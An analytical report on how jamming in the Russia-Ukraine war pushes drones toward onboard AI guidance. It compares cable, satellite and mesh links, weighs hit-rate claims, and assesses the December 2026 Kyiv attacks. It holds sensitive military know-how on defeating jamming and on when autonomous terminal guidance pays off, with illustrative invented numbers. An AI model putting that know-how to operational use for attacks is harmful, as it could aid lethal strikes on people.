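### What terminal guidance takes over

Terminal guidance replaces the pilot's radio link for the last part of the flight and doesn't need a map. Once the pilot marks a target, the software stores what the object looks like, searches each new camera image for the closest match, and steers to keep the object in the right part of the picture.

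The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its module to CSIS with a moving truck as the target. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square closed around the truck and the software took control of the drone. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

Letting software fly the final approach works against a small jammer because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports that the company's TFL-1 module flies the last 500 metres, and a portable jammer covers only about half of that. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company's own FPV drone flies at up to 80 km/h, and at that speed it covers 500 metres in about 22 seconds. The software also avoids the radio link's delay,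 which CSIS puts at two to three seconds, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to travel 33 to 50 metres.

The pilot still chooses the target but has to choose it earlier. During those 22 seconds, the pilot may be unable to call off the drone, even if a civilian walks into view.

Some automation can keep a drone flying through jamming without making any decisions about the target. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, also has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when the pilot loses contact. The drone can then cross the jammed area, and the pilot may be able to steer it again on the other side.

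If jamming begins before the pilot can see a target, terminal guidance has nothing to lock on to. Visual navigation can still bring the drone to a fixed target such as a building, but a truck may have moved, so the drone would have to search for it and recognise it. Jamming then starts to push the choice of target onto the drone, as well as the flying.

| What jamming has broken | What can replace it | What a person still decides |
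|---|---|---|
| The pilot's link, after the pilot has marked a target | Terminal guidance | The particular target, shortly before impact |
| Satellite navigation | Visual navigation | The route and the destination |
| Both, before anyone has seen the target | Visual navigation and target recognition | The area to search and the kinds of object to attack |

### When it pays to let the drone finish

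A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the jamming. Suppose that a drone has a 0.8 chance of reaching the target area, that the pilot's link then has a 0.4 chance of holding, and that a pilot with a working link has a 0.8 chance of hitting. Multiplying the three gives the mission about a 0.26 chance of success. With terminal guidance, the link no longer matters after the pilot has marked the target. If the software then has a 0.75 chance of keeping its lock and, when it does, a 0.9 chance of hitting, the mission's chance of success rises to 0.54.

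| Conditions | The pilot flies to the end | Terminal guidance finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming near the target | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.26 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Light jamming near the target | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.61 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Heavy jamming along the route as well | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.20 |

Under heavy jamming, terminal guidance doubles the success rate. Under light jamming, the pilot does better without it, because the software sometimes loses a target that a person would have kept. With these numbers, the two methods succeed equally often when the link holds about 84 per cent of the time. Even with very good engineers, an army that met little jamming would have much less reason to buy the module.

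When jamming also stops most drones on the way, terminal guidance still doubles the pilot's success rate, but only to one in five, because it can help only the drones that reach the last few hundred metres. If visual navigation raised the chance of reaching the area from 0.3 to 0.7, the success rate would rise to 0.47, as long as somebody could still see and mark the target. Each fix moves the weakest point to another stage of the flight, which gives developers a reason to automate that stage too.

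The same module can also improve the success rate by very different amounts, depending on the jamming. If the link holds 40 per cent of the time, the module doubles the success rate, and if the link holds 20 per cent of the time, the module quadruples it. Whether a module makes drones "four times more effective" therefore depends as much on the jamming as on the module.

### What hit rates do users and makers report?

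In a 2024 Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, an unnamed Ukrainian official said that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50 per cent, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10 per cent. The official named jamming as the main problem and predicted that AI-guided drones could reach about 80 per cent. That figure is a forecast, though people sometimes repeat it as a result, and the story does not explain how the rates for manual flying were measured.

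CSIS describes a rise from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent as a three- to fourfold gain. That multiplier fits only a starting rate near 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the gain would be seven- to eightfold. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed with the figures, which is stronger evidence than one seller's claim, although informants who talk to each other may all be repeating the same estimate. The study does not compare the same crews attacking similar targets under the same jamming with and without the software. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, so for them a rise to 70 or 80 per cent would be roughly a doubling.

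The Fourth Law's claims come from its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who sells the product. According to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*, Azhnyuk wrote that the TFL-1 made FPV drones two to three times more effective, "from what we see from the fields". Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* later gave a range of two to four times. The widely quoted fourfold improvement is the top of the manufacturer's range, and neither article describes a test.

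Users report more mixed results. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a Le Monde report that a frontline unit hit its targets with all of its first 10 TFL-1 launches. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes had succeeded. If the module worked half the time, the chance of 10 straight hits would be only about 1 in 1,000, so the two units were probably working in quite different conditions.

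Ten successes in 20 is also a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The combat hit rate that Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives for TFL-1 drones, around 80 per cent, is above that range.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. DroneXL (2026) cites a Times report that Russian jamming causes roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash before they reach their targets. If that is true of all launches, manual pilots can't be hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Jamming may have become much worse since 2024, or the older figure may leave out drones that crashed on the way. A maker who counts only flights where the software locked on to a target will get a higher hit rate than a unit that counts every drone it launches.

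The measured gain also depends on which flights use the modules. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, told Reuters in 2024 that the forces were using AI systems in a targeted way, in special operations. Comparing crews that have the modules with ordinary units would exaggerate the gain if the modules went to better crews, and understate it if commanders saved them for the best-defended targets.

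Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, another maker of terminal guidance, said that heavy jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented anyone from confirming a strike on video. The result is then uncertain in the cases where the software should help most. Units also have a financial incentive to credit the module. According to Scroll.media, a unit earns an extra ePoint for each confirmed target it destroys with a guided drone.

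None of these figures comes from a fair test, which would switch the module on for some flights and off for others at random, with the same crews and similar targets, and count every launch. The direction of the effect is still believable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which kept its lock after losing its signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said of a strike at 20 km on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

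Each of these is a single successful flight, and failures get little publicity. Trench Art, a military news site, overstates the evidence when it says the spread of AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. A doubling under heavy jamming seems plausible, but a fixed multiplier for all conditions does not.

### The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs throughout the day. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) counts 29 jet-powered drones, which damaged four apartment buildings, an educational institution and 37 vehicles, among other things. Mayor Vitali Klitschko said the attack had killed nine people and injured 47. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports 49 injured. At about 4 p.m. a drone struck beside the National Opera during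 a ballet rehearsal, setting more than a dozen cars on fire and damaging the German Embassy across the street.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises President Zelensky on defence technology, offered an explanation the same day. He said two jamming systems protected the capital. One stopped Shaheds (the usual Ukrainian name for the Geran family) from finding targets by satellite navigation, and the other blocked the radio control of drones that operators steer. He said drones with autonomous guidance could still attack and were hitting the city more or less at random.

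NV also reports that, according to Beskrestnov, a Shahed that loses remote guidance is normally programmed to search for a target until its fuel runs out. He said Russia used a different program on 2 December.

The Financial Times placed the attack in a wider trend. Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets, to get around Ukrainian jamming, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026). Analysts and Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that such a drone, when jammed, might attack any building in the city. Beskrestnov told the newspaper that under the alternative program the drone strikes anywhere. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the residential district of Obolon and killed at least four people. Another hit an apartment block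 on the outskirts and killed one.

If this account is right, people died even though the jamming worked. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's point that jamming can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. The point may well be true, though Beskrestnov has an interest in making it, since he also stressed that Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import effective missiles.

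### How well does Kyiv support the causal claim?

Some parts of the common account of the Kyiv case are much better supported than others. In that account, Ukraine jammed the drones and Russia responded by letting them choose their own targets.

It isn't clear that the drones chose their targets. A drone selects a target if it searches for a kind of object it has learned to recognise, but not in any useful sense if it just dives wherever it is after losing contact, which a timer could make it do. NV describes the drones as relying on autonomous target acquisition, but Beskrestnov's remarks about the alternative program sound more like a blind dive.

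Wreckage could settle the question, as it largely did after the July attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition software on the computer from that wreckage was unencrypted and still readable. In the statement on Kyiv, Beskrestnov pointed to the pattern of the strikes: "You see this from the events of the day."

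Outsiders can rarely check such a claim by other means, because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video (Small Wars Journal, 2026). People can easily get this wrong. RBC-Ukraine's earlier report *Russian AI drone reportedly reaches central Kyiv for the first time* relied partly on coloured markings like those on Russia's V2U, an AI-guided drone, though it allowed that an operator might have controlled the aircraft by radio. The report identified the aircraft as a Lancet, and Beskrestnov replied that no Lancet could reach Kyiv.

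The pattern of the strikes has other possible explanations. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions, and France's foreign ministry said Russia had deliberately chosen districts with embassies and government buildings. Those claims are hard to reconcile with random strikes, unless Russia deliberately sent the drones to the district but left the final target to chance. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Financial Times that the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv reflected changed Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. The damage to the Opera and the embassy is of little help in choosing between these explanations, because the two buildings face each other and one drone damaged both.

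Speed explains a good part of why the drones got through. According to Meduza (2026), Ukraine shot down 95–98 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter of 2026, but only 88 per cent of all drones on 27 August, when jet-powered ones were among them. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said it was shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026). If that rate applied on 2 December, about six of the 29 drones reached the city regardless of how they were guided, though autonomy might explain where those six hit.

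The timing fits a gradual build-up of Russian work on drone guidance better than a sudden response to the jamming over Kyiv in late 2026. The study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN found that in 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the Russian Defence Ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones. A Moscow researcher was already speaking publicly about GPS-free drone navigation in 2022. The Kyiv jamming can't have started that work, although earlier jamming at the front may have encouraged it.

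In September 2026 Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian site DOU that it was "a question of time" before Shaheds would use AI to identify targets, according to Gwara Media (2026). As late as October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described Russian operators steering camera drones over Kyiv through mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. So either radio control stopped working over Kyiv within a few weeks, or some of the drones in December still had operators. A rapid change is quite possible, because Russia could have had the software ready and switched to it when the radio links failed. In that case, jamming sped up the use of a technique that was already well into development.

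Russia may have had reasons besides jamming to fly drones without an operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports analysts' view that the daytime attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems, even though the drones are more effective at night. On this view, Kyiv was partly a test site. Daylight helps an ordinary camera, but a drone that can't transmit can't send its pictures home, so Russia would have to learn mainly from what others filmed on the ground.

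Even if jamming cut every link, it did not force the drones to attack. Someone in Russia decided what a drone should do after losing contact. It could have been programmed to return, or to crash in open country, which would have wasted the drone. Jamming makes it harder to keep a person in control, and each army decides whether to accept that difficulty or look for a way around it. Russia, for example, is testing a fibre-optic version of its Molniya drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

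Beskrestnov expects Ukraine to face the same decision. In the September interview, he predicted that jamming would eventually cover all of Russia and that Ukraine's long-range drones would need another way to navigate. If Ukraine then adopts visual navigation but people still choose the targets, jamming will have shifted navigation onto the drone but not target selection.

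## What else defeats jamming, and when does autonomy lose out?

The main objection to the claim that electronic warfare drives autonomy is that an army whose drones keep losing contact will usually choose the cheapest fix that works. Jamming breaks the pilot's link to the drone, and engineers can often repair or replace that link for less than it costs to do without the pilot. Years of jamming could then produce better radios and longer cables while people go on making the decisions.

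| Answer to jamming | What the drone must carry | Reach | Who supplies it | Counter it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frequency | Almost nothing extra | Unchanged | Many radio makers | Jamming on the new frequency |
| Protected antenna | A larger antenna | Unchanged | Specialised makers | More jammers in different places |
| Relay drones or mesh network | A radio, with other drones to pass signals on | From the border to Kyiv | Chinese radio makers, in Russia's case | Shooting down or jamming the relays |
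| Fibre-optic cable | A spool of more than 1 kg | Usually 15–25 km, sometimes 50 | Chinese fibre makers | Barriers, shotguns, cutting the cable |
| Satellite link | A terminal, lost in the attack | About 200 km behind the front | SpaceX | Jamming, or a decision by the supplier |
| Onboard guidance | A camera and a small computer | The drone's own range | Chip makers such as Nvidia | Decoys and camouflage |

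### Repairing the radio link

Switching to a new frequency costs little, but it only works until the enemy jams that frequency too. A jam-resistant antenna costs more but stays useful longer, because the enemy has to add jammers in other places to defeat it. The Geran's 16-element antenna would be much harder to fit on a small FPV drone.

A relay drone shortens the distance the signal has to travel. In the earlier example, a drone is 10 km from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, so the jamming is 2,500 times stronger than the operator's signal. If a relay 3 km overhead passes on the commands, the ratio falls to (3,000 / 200)², or 225. Hopping between 100 channels cuts it to about 2. An antenna that favours signals from above by a factor of ten then cuts it to about 0.2, making the operator's signal stronger than the jamming. With these invented numbers, the operator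 needs all three measures to stay in control without onboard guidance. A jammer ten times as powerful would overpower the signal again, so both sides would keep competing to improve their radios.

In the autumn of 2026, Russia's long-range drones over Kyiv used mesh networks, which give each message more than one route to its destination. Moroziuk reports that the Russian chains start at ground stations near the front or the borders and run from aircraft to aircraft, using Chinese-made radios. On 29 September Russia released video of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second drone circled nearly 3 km above, relaying its signals and filming the attack. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, called mesh networking "a 15-year-old consumer technology" that is hard only because everything is moving.

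Russia put people back in control of its drones over Kyiv, even though the city seems ideal for autonomy because it is far beyond the reach of any cable and its defenders jam satellite navigation. Russia had already restored human control once by satellite. *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that by December 2025 Russian Molniya drones were attacking with Starlink terminals almost daily. After SpaceX blocked Russia's unauthorised terminals in early February 2026, Russia turned to mesh radios, though it was also working on drones that need no link. Mesh may not have lasted long either, if Beskrestnov is right that jamming had cut radio control over Kyiv by December.

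### The turn to cable

Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian forces crossed into its Kursk region. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) explains that the Ukrainians there depended on a single supply road, which was an easy target. Over seven months they lost 25 per cent more vehicles than the Russians, and withdrew in March 2025.

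Both armies were also trying machine vision, the kind of software behind terminal guidance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that they had run into trouble with it and had focused on making more cabled drones instead. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025 and said it worked "mediocrely" on frontline drones. The drones' cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, and the software struggled to follow moving targets. Other makers were more positive. In summer 2025 NORDA Dynamics reported guidance over 2,000 metres.

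The position of the jammers mattered too. The head of another Ukrainian firm said in 2024 that Russia was placing them along the front line rather than near the targets. That broke the link soon after launch, before the pilot had a target to lock on to.

A cable defeats jamming without any new software, and engineers had been guiding weapons by wire for decades. It also works behind a hill, where a radio signal fades, and gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. The pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second, which may be impossible with terminal guidance under jamming. Both armies chose this option, which kept the pilot, even though jamming was heavy and terminal guidance software already existed. Their choice fits poorly with the claim that jamming takes decisions away from people.

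Cable has drawbacks too. The spool takes up payload and changes the drone's balance, and the fibre can snap if the factory winds it badly. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian crew commander says a vehicle made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Defenders use shotguns, netting and other barriers. In September 2025, military bloggers began describing 150-metre fences of spinning barbed wire, meant to catch the cable as it drags along the ground.

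### How many drones now fly on cable?

Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre-optic cable in 2026 run from 15 to 90 per cent. In January Serhii Melnyk, who heads an analytical section at Ukraine's 69th centre, told Ukrainska Pravda that they were at most 15 per cent of all drones along the front. In April Brigadier General Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of Zelensky's office, put the share at 32 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones and 24 per cent of Russia's (Levytska, 2026, *Ukraine's forces are using 30% more strike drones than Russians*). The growth from January to April is smaller than the difference between these figures, because Melnyk's total also includes reconnaissance drones, which seldom use cable.

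Palisa has an interest in showing that Ukraine has caught up, and the Russian share can only be an estimate, but the figures fit with others. Palisa also said that Ukraine was using 1.3 times as many strike drones as Russia, which would mean about 1.7 times as many fibre-optic ones. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) reports that a Russian manufacturer put Russian output at more than 50,000 a month. If Russia was using about that many, Ukraine was using some 87,000. The Ukrainian defence ministry's delivery figures, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026), come to at least 86,000 a month for early 2026. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since units also buy drones elsewhere and production is not the same as use, but it makes Palisa's figures more believable.

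The highest figures for fiber-optic drone use are local. A Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region said in May that 90 per cent of Russian attack drones there were on cable (Gwara Media, *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, however, has relayed a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russians in the Kharkiv direction mostly flew by radio because they lacked trained operators for cable. The two accounts may describe different months or sectors. In September, Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) put the share at 70 per cent for Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, but this one service may not resemble the rest of the army.

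The best estimate for the whole front in the spring of 2026 is therefore about a third of Ukraine's strike drones and a quarter of Russia's. Most of the others still used radio.

### The price of fibre

Ukraine makes no optical fibre. Russia's only plant stopped work after Ukrainian attacks in April and May 2025, according to The Insider, so both armies now depend on China. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) said in May that the price of a 50 km spool had gone from $300 to "easily $2500". The Financial Times, as cited by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, reported a rise from about $4 to $30 a kilometre between the spring and November. Vesti has reason to emphasise Ukraine's difficulties, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* also reports a tenfold rise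 at a Ukrainian firm.

Drones and data centres compete for the same fibre. The market analysis *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens* (Ali, 2026) treats AI data centres as the main source of growth and drones as an addition. The American Ceramic Society blames drones more. Either way, building AI data centres is raising the price of fibre-optic control, the main alternative to AI guidance.

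Russia also pays more for fibre, with prices up 2.5 to 4 times in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China* (2026). But it is buying on a huge scale and pushing Ukraine out of the market, according to 15min's Lithuanian report *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą*. The shortage should therefore give Ukraine a stronger reason than Russia to turn to software. Analyst Roy Gardiner told 404 Media that he expects scarce fibre to speed up work on partial autonomy.

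So far armies have mostly found ways to keep using fibre-optic cable. In March, Ukraine changed its contracts so that the price of a drone could follow the price of fibre. Russia has begun putting cable on the fixed-wing Molniya, which somewhat reduces the drone's range and warhead size. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia stepped up its use of these drones in several sectors in November. The steepest price rises are recent, though, and their effect may take longer to appear.

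### When the supplier controls the link

Cable cannot reach the roads and depots that mid-range drones attack, so Ukrainian pilots steer many of these drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink. On the night of 14 October 2026, connections began to drop whenever a drone flew faster than a threshold that ranged from 72 to 161 km/h. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX imposed the limit at the White House's request. Service later recovered, but in November Zelensky said a cap of 161 km/h was back along the whole front and in occupied territory.

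SpaceX told Altman that "there has been no change" (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026), and Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue. Two soldiers told Cook that the limits were still in place in mid-November (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026). A Ukrainian official claimed that every mission was failing by the third day (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Rob Lee's account, based on a conversation with a frontline unit, that mid-range drones still flew but had to fly slower, so Russia intercepted more of them.

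Several independent accounts describe the same speed limit, so some restriction probably exists, though its cause is unclear. The limit has much the same effect as jamming, but it requires no Russian equipment and Ukrainian engineers cannot overcome it with a better antenna. Ukraine is building its own satellite network, but its officials admit it will not come close to replacing SpaceX's. A drone that can finish its mission alone would be worth more to Ukraine after November than before, even if Russian jamming had not changed.

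### When onboard guidance wins

For a short-range attack, the choice between cable and software depends mainly on price and on how well the software works. A $500 FPV drone attacking a target 20 km away by cable under heavy jamming might have a 0.8 chance of reaching the area, the same chance that the cable holds and the same chance of hitting, so its overall chance of success is 0.51. With terminal guidance, the overall chance is 0.54 if the software keeps its lock 75 per cent of the time, and 0.29 if it does so only 40 per cent of the time. The cost per hit is the price of the drone and its equipment divided by the chance of success. The table shows the most an army should pay for a guidance module before cable becomes the better buy.

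| How often the software keeps its lock | Fibre at $4 per km | Fibre at $30 per km |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Nothing: cable wins even if the module is free | About $120 |
| 75 per cent | About $110 | About $660 |

The success rates are invented, but other rates would give a similar pattern. When fibre was cheap and machine vision was immature, as in early 2025, cable was the sensible choice. If only the software improves or only fibre becomes more expensive, a module is worth little more than $100, but if both happen it is worth several times that. Cheaper chips matter most when only one of these changes has happened, because a fall in the module's price from $300 to $100 would then make it a better choice than cable.

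A shortage of pilots also favours some kinds of autonomy over cabled drones, which keep their pilots busy from launch to impact. Terminal guidance may let a less skilled pilot hit the target, but it saves almost none of the pilot's time. At 80 km/h, a drone takes 15 minutes to fly 20 km, and terminal guidance controls it for only about the last 22 seconds. For one person to handle several drones, software has to fly most of the route, and it saves the most time if it also searches for the target.

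Beyond about 50 km, cable is no longer an option, and autonomy competes with satellite links and mesh networks instead. Autonomy is most useful where an enemy or a supplier can cut off several of these at once. The computer is also easier to afford on a larger drone. A $500 computer would double the price of a $500 FPV drone but add only about 5 per cent to that of a Hornet, which Horowitz and colleagues say costs just under $10,000 to produce.

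On this reasoning, AI guidance should spread sooner in mid-range drones than in FPVs, and that is broadly what happened. The manufacturer who called machine vision raw also said that terminal guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In 2026, the partly AI-guided Hornet became one of Ukraine's main weapons against Russian supply routes. This is only a rough test, because mid-range drones of every kind were spreading that year, and their targets, such as lorries on open roads, may be easier for software to recognise than soldiers in a tree line.

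Hornets have also flown with Starlink terminals, so onboard guidance had not made the link to a pilot unnecessary. The speed cap gives some idea of how much the pilots still contributed. According to Lee, crews slowed down to keep the connection, even though more of their drones were then shot down. If software could have done the rest of the job, they could have flown at full speed and let the connection drop. But some crews may have slowed down because they had orders to keep a person in control, and others because they were flying models without AI guidance.

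## How much autonomy is in use in Ukraine?

In Ukraine, software now steers many drones over the last stretch of an attack, and Russia has flown drones that appear to select their own targets. How often either happens is much less clear. Manufacturers count the modules they supply and armies count the drones they launch, but nobody has published a count of the attacks that succeeded because of the software.

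### Two false starts

Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone brought automatic target lock to the front in the second half of 2023. The lock was unreliable at first, and in January 2024 a Lancet swerved away from an armoured vehicle into debris. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Lancets hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but that combat footage did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, cites only promotional videos and Russian media reports as support for AI on the Lancet in 2023. The January miss is better evidence of automation than the hits, because a human pilot could have scored the hits but would be unlikely to have given up an armoured vehicle for debris.

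Ukraine also had a false start with AI-guided drones. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the drone-software firm Twist Robotics, dates the country's first large-scale use of them to March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June. In *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a mid-2025 Euromaidan Press article, he says a company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training, so units set them up badly and soldiers concluded that guidance did not work. Sakharchuk sells a rival product, but soldiers also complained to Euromaidan Press about unfinished software.

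The price of a simple module does not explain the collapse. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, estimated that basic AI targeting adds about $150 to the cost of a drone. For a $500 drone, that is a 30% increase, so the module pays for itself once it makes a hit 1.3 times as likely. Soldiers who had already bought kits that failed had little reason to expect that much improvement.

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Both had fielded limited versions but needed more time, testing and investment to deploy them in large numbers. Frontliner, by contrast, reports that AI modules for target recognition and terminal guidance came into widespread use in Russian drones during 2024, but gives no quantities. The Institute was writing closer to the events and drew on developers' and soldiers'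 accounts, so its assessment is the better guide to mid-2025.

Soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press that summer mostly agreed with the Institute. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused the AI and it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. In one attack on a hidden vehicle in the Kharkiv region, his unit switched the AI on only after the first hit. He found it most useful when the target was already burning.

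Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas said that AI targeting worked best against fixed, valuable targets such as radars and jamming stations 40 to 120 km from the front, where friendly troops were less likely to be in the way. Units generally avoided it near the front line. Ukraine also used AI in its Spiderweb attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, but Shipovich said it mainly stabilized the drones and helped their operators, and made no decisions about targets.

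### Counting modules and counting strikes

AI guidance came into large-scale use first in FPV drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates this to 2025, and to the spring of 2026 for mid-range drones. The best support for the 2025 date is NORDA Dynamics' total of more than 50,000 terminal-guidance modules by the end of that year.

That is still a small number beside the 4 million drones that Ukraine made in 2025. Even if all of NORDA's modules had gone onto those drones, they would have equipped only about one in 80. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on guidance systems, but equipping even a tenth of the year's drones would have taken 400,000 modules, eight times NORDA's total. Many crews could therefore have known AI guidance well while most drones flew without it.

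The number of guided strikes is smaller still. Suppose, using invented figures, that units launch 80 per cent of 50,000 modules, 60 per cent of those drones reach the target area, pilots switch on the guidance in half of the attacks, and half of those attacks hit. The 50,000 modules would then produce 6,000 guided hits. Pilots would have made some of those hits anyway by steering to the end.

The published figures for the best-known systems count different things:

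| System | What the figure counts | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORDA Dynamics' Underdog | Modules supplied by the end of 2025 | More than 50,000 | The New York Times |
| The Fourth Law's TFL-1 | Modules bought by one brigade | 100 | Le Monde |
| Bumblebee | Combat flights by spring 2025 | More than 1,000 | The manufacturer's pamphlet |
| Swarmer | Group missions by mid-2025 | More than 100 | Euromaidan Press |
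| Hornet | Drones used in three months of 2026 | More than 10,000 | One defence source, through Janes |

The Bumblebee and Swarmer figures come closest to measuring actual use, but neither includes the number of hits. The Fourth Law has put its module into mass production with the drone maker Vyriy, so one brigade's order is weak evidence of how many units now use it.

### Ten thousand Hornets

Ukraine's use of the Hornet loitering munition is the strongest sign that AI guidance has moved beyond trials in mid-range drones. A defence source told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the previous three months, and that most Hornet strikes had used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

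All of this comes from one unnamed person, but the quantity is believable. It works out at about 110 drones a day. At just under $10,000 each, the drones would have cost about $100 million to produce. According to Kryzhanivska, Ukraine has set aside around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. The Hornets would therefore have taken little more than 1 per cent of a quarter's drone budget and made up fewer than one in 200 of the drones Ukraine planned to buy in that quarter.

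It is less clear where the Hornets struck. Rozouvan places the targets inside Russia, whereas Axe describes mid-range drones attacking supply convoys behind the front in eastern and southern Ukraine. The source may have counted occupied territory too. If not, the total number of Hornet strikes would be even higher.

The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" also leaves unclear whether the software or a pilot decides to attack. Janes' reference work credits the Hornet with a system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but a pilot could still review its detections and approve the attack before the drone engages. In Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, from October 2026, Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still make the decisions about lethal force, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. But Ukrainian crews had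 trouble when their satellite links slowed down in the autumn, which suggests that pilots were still doing much of the work. The evidence supports thousands of attacks in which software flew the final approach, but it doesn't show whether people or software chose the targets.

Rozouvan also cites a source in Russia's security services, who told the state news agency TASS on the same day that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew autonomously along pre-programmed routes, while some of those sent against high-value targets remained under active human control. This account, if accurate, confirms only autonomous navigation. The early Gerans also flew to fixed coordinates without a pilot, but they did not select targets.

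Visual navigation has spread with less publicity than AI targeting. By mid-2025, the Czech company LPP Holding had supplied Ukraine with hundreds of drones that fly without a satellite connection, according to Euromaidan Press. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN found that Russia's Geran-4, Geran-5 and much smaller Molniya drones use the same visual-navigation module, called Susanin. Russia can therefore improve one module and install it on several types of drone.

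### Russian drones that select targets

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, has the longest record of apparently choosing its own targets. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described six Russian drones flying together, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. The description matches the V2U. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. They used visual navigation, detected and classified objects, and did not need an operator to authorise the strike.

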